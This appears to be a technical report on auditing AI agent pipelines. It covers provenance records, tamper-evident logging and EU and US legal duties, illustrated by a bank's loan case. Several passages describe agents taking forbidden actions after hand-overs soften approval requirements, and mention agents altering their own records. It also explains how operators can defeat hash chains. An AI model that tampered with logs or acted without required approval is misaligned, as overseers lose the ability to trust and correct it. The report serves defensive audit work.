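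Zhan and colleagues tested 49 combinations of memory-writing method and model on pairs of histories that differed only in the source of one claim. In 48 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. The other avoided this error only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. All the combinations often omitted these claims, saving 26 per cent of them on average, but about two-thirds of those saved had lost the limits on their use. When agents worked from memories that gave no source, they carried out the requested action about half the time, whether or not the user had authorised it.

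Adding the source to the memory's wording helped only a little, and a separate label for each memory's authority worked much better. In a full test with one combination of models, automatically assigned labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of authorised tasks completed barely changed. In an audit log, the label and a reference to the original message belong in the record of the memory write, because the original conversation may be months old by the time another run reads the memory.

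When a main agent hands work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context, neither automatically sees the other's context. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, presents this as an advantage because the main agent gets back only the result, which keeps its context short. However, the main agent then learns of a failure only if the sub-agent reports it. In a case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a sub-agent looking for economic data could not open a World Bank page because of the site's policy on automated access.

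Information lost on the way to a sub-agent is just as hard to notice. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) found that models writing instructions for sub-agents sometimes omitted background the sub-agent needed, although the instructions looked complete. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often this happened in one system, whose coding sub-agent received only what the main agent wrote in two free-text fields. In 29 of 292 builds, the main agent had a required field name but never passed it on. In the compliance tasks, where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others. The test could distinguish these losses from coding mistakes because it compared what the main agent had with what it sent. An organisation needs records of both to do the same.

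A hand-over can mention every fact and still weaken a requirement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied workflows in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that an action needed approval first. In one example, the hand-over mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent went ahead. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 per cent of hand-overs had weakened or lost the requirement. The tasks were artificial and the hand-overs were designed to stress-test the requirement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

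In a test more useful to auditors, Sun and colleagues kept damaged hand-overs fixed and changed only the receiving agent's instructions. The agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs without a reminder to check authorisation, and in 1.6 per cent with one. An auditor who checked only the final actions would have passed nearly all the runs with the reminder, despite their damaged hand-overs. A simple search for the word "approval" would also have missed the damage. The hand-over record needs to state whether the condition blocks the action, what would satisfy it, who can do that, and what the agent may do in the meantime.

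An agent or its user may abandon a line of work and roll back to an earlier point. Removing the abandoned steps from the transcript doesn't restore a changed file or recall an email. The model's server may also retain those steps. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found that when a serving session keeps its cache, an abandoned branch changed a later decision in 25 of 63 test cases.

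### A record at every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's information among four stores: the current context, the full session history, the memory that lasts across runs, and the environment, meaning the files, web pages and other things the agent works on. They identify eight kinds of transfer between stores or to a sub-agent, and propose that the harness write a record each time one occurs.

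| Transfer | Main contents of the record | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: tool output enters the context | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash, the tool call that produced it | Ordinary code |
| Context assembly | Hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories | Ordinary code |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user instructions kept or dropped, reference to the full history | Code for identifiers, a model for instructions |
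| Memory write | Source segments, authority label, writer, result of any verification | Code for the source, a model for the label |
| Consolidation: merging saved memories | Source segments, authority label, entries replaced or revoked | Code for the source, a model for the label |
| Action | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, the approval and how often the agent has used it | Mostly ordinary code |
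| Rollback | Restored snapshots, matching server session, effects already carried out | Ordinary code |
| Delegation | Task, origin of its inputs, permissions passed on, result returned | Ordinary code |

All eight records share one format, which lists the input and output segments, each with an identifier and a hash. The output of one transfer is the input of another, so an auditor's software can link the records into a lineage graph. The harness writes the records because a model's own account of what it read may be wrong. The design depends on the harness writing truthful records, and it adds protection against later tampering.

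Summaries are hard to record usefully in any such graph. If one summary replaces 50 earlier messages, the simplest record has an arrow from each message to the summary, so the auditor learns little about where a particular sentence came from. Similarly, if a summary takes the lowest trust label among its sources, a single untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

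A working version of the design was tested on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal, and each of the others contained a deliberate fault. The faulty runs were divided into six groups of 20: untrusted input, instructions lost in compaction, memories that had lost their source, reuse of old approvals, incomplete rollback, and sub-agents exceeding their limits. The test compared how well different kinds of log could be used to detect a fault and find the step where it began.

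| Log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lifecycle spans in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard spans produced many false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate use of special permissions looked like a violation. Checks written in ordinary code missed ten faulty runs in which a summary had dropped a user's instruction but no identifier that the code could match. Model-based checks caught eight of them.

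Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields from the full records to see which ones mattered. Without the identifiers and labels that link segments, correct tracing fell from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. Without the fields for approvals and server sessions it fell to 65.0 per cent, and without the comparison of content before and after a rewrite it fell to 83.3 per cent.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the same two people chose the faults and the fields that detect them. In the removal tests on 120 faulty runs, the three reductions lost 60, 40 and 18 correct answers. These losses add up to exactly the 118 faults that the full records had traced, as one would expect if each fault had been built to show up in one group of fields. The experiment shows that a log without a given field misses the faults that only this field can reveal, and that the fields work together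 in real code. It doesn't establish that transfer records would find 98 per cent of the faults in a bank's pipeline, where nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. The paper recommends tests with live models in production.

The overhead figures are easier to apply to other systems. In 20,000 trials, the records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. Writing and checking a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of transfer. Compaction was the slowest because the code compares identifiers before and after. These delays are negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. The figures exclude the full text, which the harness stores elsewhere, and the extra model calls needed to check whether a summary has kept the user's instructions, whose overhead has not been measured.

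### From a claim back to its evidence

A complete lineage graph of a long agent session can be too large to read. Reviewers often start from one statement in the final answer and want to know what supports it. Kim and colleagues built LEDGER to help them find out. It runs alongside a programming agent (Codex in the prototype) and copies the session's transcript. Ordinary code first turns the transcript into records that preserve the messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups these records into small units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspecting data or testing a change. It also adds labelled arrows to show, for example, that a command produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim.

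In one of two examples, the agent had to clean air-quality measurements and describe the typical daily pattern of pollution. Its first script failed because it needed a software package that was not installed. The agent repaired the script and reran it. A reviewer could follow the arrows from the claim in the final report to the tables and the plot, and from there to the failed run, the repair and the successful run.

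In the other example, the agent wrote a new function for NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, and the function passed its tests. The agent then checked how existing functions in the library treat missing nodes, and added a safeguard and another test. Its final message reported a single passing test run. The graph showed which behaviour each test had covered, and that the agent had added the safeguard only after the first tests had passed.

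Both examples show that someone can build such a graph from an ordinary session and follow it from a claim to the original records. They don't measure how often the arrows are right. Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures, and they did not test whether reviewers with the graph find more errors or finish sooner. They acknowledge that the model's grouping and arrows can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. An arrow labelled "supports" is the model's interpretation, and a reviewer has to open the linked file to check whether it supports the claim.

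The bank needs less guesswork than this because, in a fixed chain, the harness can track which step supplied each segment of a context and record those arrows during the run. A reviewer who followed the arrows back from "income too low" would find that no step had checked the €1,900.

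## Protecting the records against alteration and gaps

In the refused applicant's case, the main evidence is a number in the bank's own log. If an employee changed it from €1,900 to €3,100, the log would no longer show that the payslip was misread, and the auditor would blame the recommendation step for refusing someone with enough income. Hashes can expose such a change if someone outside the bank keeps a few bytes of data. Finding an event that nobody recorded requires a second source of evidence, because hashes cannot reveal it.

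### Who might change a log

The bank, as the operator, is in the best position to change the log because its administrators control the store, the recording software and usually any secret keys. An intruder might edit the log to hide a break-in. An agent could alter its own records if the harness saves them where the agent's tools can write.

Anthropic's case studies of harmful behaviour by models include an agent altering records. But as of mid-2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list of real cases, contained none in which an agent had effectively erased evidence from its logs. Tampering by the agent is also the easiest threat to reduce. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* keeps the log in a store that the agent cannot modify, but it does not cover an operator who rewrites that store.

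Older work on secure logs mostly assumed an honest operator whose computer an intruder later takes over. It tried to protect the entries written before the break-in, since no cryptographic method can make an intruder write true entries afterwards. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), instead treat the operator as untrusted throughout. That assumption suits an audit better, because the operator here is the bank, which is the party under investigation. They consider it impractical to stop an operator from destroying or altering records in its own custody, so they aim to make such tampering detectable.

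### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the record and the hash of the entry before it. If *x* is a record, *h* a hash and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *x*ᵢ).

The first three steps of the loan run could produce the entries below, which for simplicity hold only each step's output. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters. Real hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

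| Entry | Output | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly income: €1,900 | 0000 | 7b2e |
| 2 | Lending rules, version 12 | 7b2e | c418 |
| 3 | Refuse | c418 | 05da |

Suppose the employee changes the income to €3,100. The auditor's software recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets e96f, which doesn't match the stored 7b2e. If the employee also replaces 7b2e with e96f, entry 1 passes, but entry 2 still contains 7b2e as its previous hash. Updating that value changes the hash of entry 2, which breaks the link to entry 3. The employee has to recompute every later hash, and the final hash is then no longer 05da.

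The software must turn a record into the same bytes every time, or an unaltered log will fail the check. In JSON, a common text format, the same data can be written with its fields in a different order or its numbers in a different form. Recorders therefore follow fixed rules for writing each record, and an outside auditor needs to know those rules. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents with SHA-256 chaining and optional signatures. One of several competing proposals, the IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such records is new.

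### Keys and outside witnesses

Anyone who can write to the whole store can easily recompute the chain, since an ordinary computer can calculate a million hashes in seconds. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves, so deleting the refusal in entry 3 leaves no broken link. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, reports both weaknesses in the system's log. The log's chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

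Adding a secret key to each hash calculation prevents someone who can edit the file but lacks the key from producing valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain on logs of ten entries. In 500 trials, the check caught every changed, deleted, reordered or forged entry. The result confirms that the code works, but the trials didn't include logs with the end cut off or an attacker who had the key.

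A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to verify, so an auditor can check entries without being able to forge them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest separate signatures for each organisation that writes to a shared log. But the bank can still sign a false history with its own private key, and so can an intruder who steals that key.

After each entry, the recorder can compute a new key from the old one with a function that nobody can reverse, then destroy the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the current key and can't forge the morning's entries. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits this method to the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey. The bank can still forge entries if it secretly keeps the first key.

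An outside witness has to keep a record that the operator cannot change. This record, called a checkpoint, needs only the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness holds "3 entries, 05da", the bank cannot present two entries, or three entries ending in a different hash, without being detected. A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. Someone can still cut off later entries unnoticed, as *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) notes about its own log. If the bank sends a checkpoint every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of entries undetected.

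Halo-record, an open-source tool by Brian Kuan, works this way. It records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a chained file, and can send a count and the latest hash to a witness. An operator who holds the chain alone can edit an entry and recompute the hashes, so Halo's project page goes too far when it states that even then the chain proves nobody edited or reordered the entries. A reader raised this problem when Kuan presented the tool on the forum Hacker News. Another commenter argued that the chain only makes sense if the operator publishes entries quickly. Kuan agreed in *Show HN* and said scheduled checkpoints serve this purpose. A customer who expects a checkpoint can also see when it is missing.

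Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customer. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness service, but a forum reader objected that no well-known organisation runs one yet. The tool stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw inputs, so in the loan case the bank would have to keep the payslips and the full context elsewhere. The project page gives no measurements of speed or storage.

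An operator can also keep two valid chains and show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant. Neither would notice unless they compared their chains. Crosby and Wallach therefore propose that recipients share checkpoints with one another, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same version. NovaFabric requires several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

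### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

An auditor checking one entry against the latest hash in a plain chain needs every entry in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In a log of four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the software hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the root.

```
          root
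         /    \
       ab      cd
      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d
```

To prove that the €1,900 entry belongs to this log, the bank gives the auditor the entry and the hashes b and cd. This is called an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the entry to get a, combines it with b to get ab, combines that with cd, and compares the result with the root the witness holds. The auditor never receives the other three entries, which may concern other applicants.

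Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach found that, in a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event belonged to the log took about 3 kilobytes with their tree, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log, so a dishonest operator could include an entry in November's tree and leave it out of December's. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that the operator can also prove that a later version extends an earlier one. Suppose the witness holds the root for three entries and receives a new root for seven. The operator supplies five hashes: ab, c, d, ef and g. The witness recomputes the old root from ab and c, and the new root from all five. If both match the roots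 it holds, the first three entries are unchanged. For a million entries, such a proof needs at most about 40 hashes.

These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under it. Crosby and Wallach conclude that every root must have some chance of being audited and that at least one auditor must be honest. Random checks can be enough, because an operator that tampers regularly is very likely to be caught eventually.

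An auditor can also use the tree to check that search results are complete. If the recorder flags every refusal at the time of logging, each branch can have a flag that is on whenever any entry below it is flagged. The hashes cover these flags. The auditor can then ask for all refusals and check that every branch the bank left out has its flag off. This works only for refusals that the recorder logged and flagged correctly.

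### What the protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods for AI agents. The system chains the records and groups them into batches of 100 events by default. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch and adds the tree's root to a second chain, which links the batches. For each batch, it publishes the latest 32-byte hash of the second chain on a public blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers.

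On artificial workloads, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging. Each event used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the system had to close a batch and sign the blockchain transaction. In normal use, it could send that transaction in the background. As with the transfer records, the delay is negligible next to a model call.

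Based on measured usage and assumed prices, publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the bank, 100,000 events would cover 20,000 loan runs of five steps each. At one event per second, a batch closes every 100 seconds, so new entries remain exposed for roughly that long.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees detected those changes too. Only the published hashes exposed a second, conflicting history. As with the keyed chain, these results mainly show that known methods work in this code.

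The paper also compares places to put the latest hash:

| Where the latest hash goes | What the verifier has to trust | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside | The operator | None |
| A signed file | The signing key | Negligible |
| A transparency log, which is a public log that only grows | The log's operator | Low |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Low |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Medium |

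The blockchain's advantage is that two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a trusted party beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, but they did not test these alternatives. A bank that already answers to a supervisor could send the hashes to that supervisor, so the blockchain seems unnecessary in the loan case.

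### Write-once storage

Hashes can expose a change but cannot restore the original. If the bank loses the record of step 1, the witness's hash proves only that a record existed. Write-once storage helps preserve the record itself, because it allows new data to be added but blocks changes and deletions, usually until a set date.

This protection depends on the system that enforces it. Many products enforce the rule in software on ordinary disks, so someone with full administrative rights and physical access may be able to get around it. Crosby and Wallach raise the same objection to write-only appliances, which are secure only if they work correctly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the operator controls an append-only log, others must still trust the operator.

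Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For disputes with outsiders, the bank can combine the two methods by storing the log on write-once media and giving the latest hash to a witness. Crosby and Wallach's tree can be written to such media because finished parts of it never change. Neither method deals with records that the law later requires the bank to delete.

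### Events that never reached the log

A log can pass all these checks and still be incomplete or false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a programming agent's log and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes after falsifying the content.

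The same problem occurs without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, records were missing from 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record of the traffic.

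*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing a log cannot reveal actions that were never logged. If every email in an agent's log was properly approved but the agent also sent an unapproved email that nobody logged, the entries, signatures and witness's hashes would be the same as if that email had never been sent. Checking them therefore cannot reveal it. To confirm that a person approved every email, an auditor needs a record from outside the agent's control that would include unlogged emails.

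Sequence numbers can reveal some gaps. If the harness numbers each operation before starting it, a log with entries 1, 2 and 4 is missing one, and a final record of the total reveals losses at the end of the run. If the recorder instead numbers events as they arrive, the numbers can't reveal events that never reached it, and an action that bypasses the harness never gets a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, which can detect a missing batch but not an event left out of a batch. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible.

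An auditor can check the bank's log of model calls against the vendor's records. If the bank logged 60,000 calls in November and the vendor billed it for 60,400, the bank has 400 calls to explain, although another team may have used the same account. A bill gives only totals, so a missing record and a duplicate could cancel out. Request identifiers allow the auditor to match individual calls and find the missing ones. The auditor should also look for calls that appear only in the bank's log, because they may have been fabricated.

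Evidence for this method is encouraging but comes from controlled tests. Dai and colleagues recorded the harness's actions and its exchanges with the model in a ledger kept outside the harness. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the harness's log caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The vendor's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger byte for byte. Careful reading was a poor substitute for this comparison, as a panel of people reading a different set of logs flagged 37 per cent of the altered ones and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones.

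Vendor records cover only the model calls, so the auditor needs records of everything else from the systems involved. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The comparison doesn't explain the difference. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The bank could compare its logged approvals with the mailing service's list of refusal letters. If the approval log is complete, one letter without an approval would disprove the claim that an officer approves every refusal. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every letter to an approval and be sure that no letter could leave by another route.

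*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls sign a receipt for what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log with outside witnesses. If a bank's agent looked up a customer in a credit register, the register could prove it even if the bank's log omitted the lookup. But the register would have to adopt the system, and it has less reason to want it than the bank's auditor does.

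### Correct records of wrong facts

A complete, unaltered log can still mislead a reader who mistakes a recorded statement for a fact. Zhao gives the example of an email that a user seemed to have approved in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy required an approval in a separate authorisation system, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, but that system had no such approval. The log proved only that the agent's interface had recorded a click under the user's account.

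The bank can avoid that problem by having a separate system record the officer's approval and a hash of the letter. Even then, the record can't show whether the officer read or understood the letter. The false €1,900 is easier to check. If the harness also logged hashes of the payslip files at step 1, the auditor can confirm that the files they have are the ones the model received, and then add up the income.

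## What laws and supervisors require, and how logs serve as evidence

Few laws require an organisation to keep every prompt and output of a language model. The EU AI Act imposes a general duty to log, but the company that builds a system decides most of what goes into the log. US rules for brokers, hospitals and lenders, and the EU's data-protection law, require records or explanations for narrower purposes. A bank that logs all five steps of its loan pipeline may keep more data than these laws require but still lack some of the required documents.

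### What the EU AI Act requires a log to contain

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its logging duties on high-risk systems. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's handbook promoted by Microsoft, describes two groups of these systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The loan pipeline falls under Annex III because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting applications before a person evaluates them. Step 1 alone might qualify because it only reads income from payslips, but the whole pipeline recommends whether to grant the loan.

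The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The bank built the pipeline for its own use, so it is both. Under the amended Article 25, the bank and the model vendor, which supplies a component, must agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The bank could use that agreement to obtain exact model versions and request identifiers.

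The logging rule itself is short. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose;
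- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

At the bank, a rise in refusals of applicants from one postcode would matter for the first purpose, the share of misread payslips for the second, and how many recommendations officers overturn for the third.

The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include input data from searches that found no match. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance page, wrongly presents these fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. A bank that followed it would create a log field for a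 reference database its pipeline doesn't have, and could omit the lending rules its pipeline uses.

Article 12 therefore doesn't explicitly require a provider to keep every prompt and output, but timestamps and model names may not be enough. OpenTelemetry's default fields would not show that step 1 was misreading payslips, so a supervisor could reasonably conclude that a log limited to them fails the first purpose. The bank would have a stronger case for compliance if it logged each step's output and the inputs needed to check it.

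### Two unfinished standards

Standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging for AI systems in general. Its draft went to a vote in November 2025, and Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, also lists the European version as a final draft. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) builds on the international text and ties it to Article 12. CEN sent this draft out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in May 2027.

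Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A draft standard doesn't create that presumption for the bank, but it can help the bank decide what to log.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft put to the vote, makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. A log entry can contain a timestamp, the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what they need to log until the system is running. The draft requires the technical documentation to justify the choice of events and the accuracy of the timestamps, and to specify what happens if the log runs out of memory.

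The draft's triggers for a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human intervention. Step 1 of the loan run would have set off none of these, because the software reported no error and €1,900 is an ordinary income. A user's request and its outcome are also triggers, but those entries would record the application and the refusal, not necessarily the income figure produced in between. Under this approach, the bank's log would include that figure only if the bank had already identified misread incomes as a risk.

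CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition concerns the system rather than individual decisions like the one the applicant is complaining about. The loan run could meet the definition even though the income was false, because the right version of the pipeline processed the right kind of application.

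CEN's definition of an event is more helpful to the auditor because it includes an expected change that doesn't occur, such as an approval that never came. Logging a missing approval takes more work than logging one that was given, because some component has to track which approvals are due.

### How long to keep logs, and who can see them

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 19 unchanged. It requires providers to keep their logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so if the bank had bought the pipeline as an online service, part of the log might be the seller's responsibility. Financial institutions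 keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

Technical documentation must be kept much longer, until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. An organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period could still describe the design of its pipeline years later, but seven months after a refusal it might have no record of the run. An applicant can easily take that long to learn what went wrong. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require logs to be kept until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. Data-protection law, by contrast, creates pressure to delete logs earlier.

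If the competent authority makes a reasoned request, a provider must give it access to the logs under the provider's control. The amended Act also gives new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. These powers cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They wouldn't cover the bank's pipeline, which runs on another company's model.

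### Monitoring, incidents and the right to an explanation

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs after release, and to follow a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template, but providers still need the monitoring system and the plan. The bank's plan might include a monthly comparison of extracted incomes with the payslips they came from. The log would supply the figures, and the plan would state who compares them and how many errors lead to a correction.

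Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One misread payslip would probably not qualify. If the pipeline had refused people based on postcodes that acted as a proxy for ethnic background, the bank might have to report that as a breach of the ban on discrimination.

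A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The normal limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. The bank could use its lineage records to find the affected runs within that time. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. If a developer rewrote the prompt for step 3 and deleted the old one before then, the bank could breach that rule.

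Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but has no right under Article 86 to the log itself. The bank could explain that one model call read the payslips, another recommended refusal and an officer approved it, and that the decision relied on an income of €1,900. The applicant would immediately see that the figure was wrong.

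### When the duties begin

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19, 21, 25 and 26. Delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. The rules now apply to Annex III systems, such as the loan pipeline, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

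The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a later chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. By their wording, these three articles already apply. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk has been postponed, so it is uncertain whether an applicant refused in November 2026 could rely on Article 86.

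The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems put into service before the postponed date from most of the Act, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The bank's pipeline was running in November 2026, so the bank could keep using it after December 2027 without taking on the logging duties, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

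A pipeline built on language models could easily lose this exception, which CMS calls a "strategically valuable opportunity", because developers keep rewriting prompts and vendors keep replacing models. The Act doesn't specify whether a new model version is a significant change in design. To rely on the exception, the bank would need a record of every change to the model, the prompts and the harness, so it would still have to keep much of the log it hoped to avoid.

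### US rules for brokers, hospitals and lenders

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists categories of records that securities brokers and dealers must keep and sets a retention period for each, commonly three or six years. One category is communications about the firm's business, including any approvals of them. If a model drafts an email and the firm sends it to a client, the firm must keep the email and any approval for three years. The rule doesn't mention prompts, so the firm has to work out whether the prompt behind the email fits a listed category.

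The SEC also regulates how firms store electronic records. Since a 2022 amendment, a firm can use either write-once storage or a system with a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, and the firm must be able to re-create the original record from it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used. Nothing in the AI Act describes the contents of a language model's log so directly, but FINRA does not present this as a new obligation.

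The Security Rule under the US law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. The rule does not specify which fields to log. It is mainly about security, so if a hospital's pipeline summarised patient files, the most useful entries would show who had opened which file and when. The hospital must also review these records regularly.

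In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them of their right to request those reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, but they don't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

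Suppose the refused applicant had applied in the United States. The official sample form lists the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which matches the reason given in step 3. The bank could send a notice with that reason without stating the €1,900, and the applicant might never discover the error. The notice would also be incomplete if the postcode had been a principal reason for the refusal, and the log cannot show whether it was.

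Regulation B's retention rule may cover more of a pipeline than its duty to explain does. The lender must keep the application, and any other written or recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. On a plain reading, that covers the payslips, the lending rules and the €1,900 that step 3 received. Although the rule was written long before language models, it describes what a useful log contains better than Article 12 of the AI Act does. Its retention period is also about four times the Act's minimum.

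### Explanations under the GDPR

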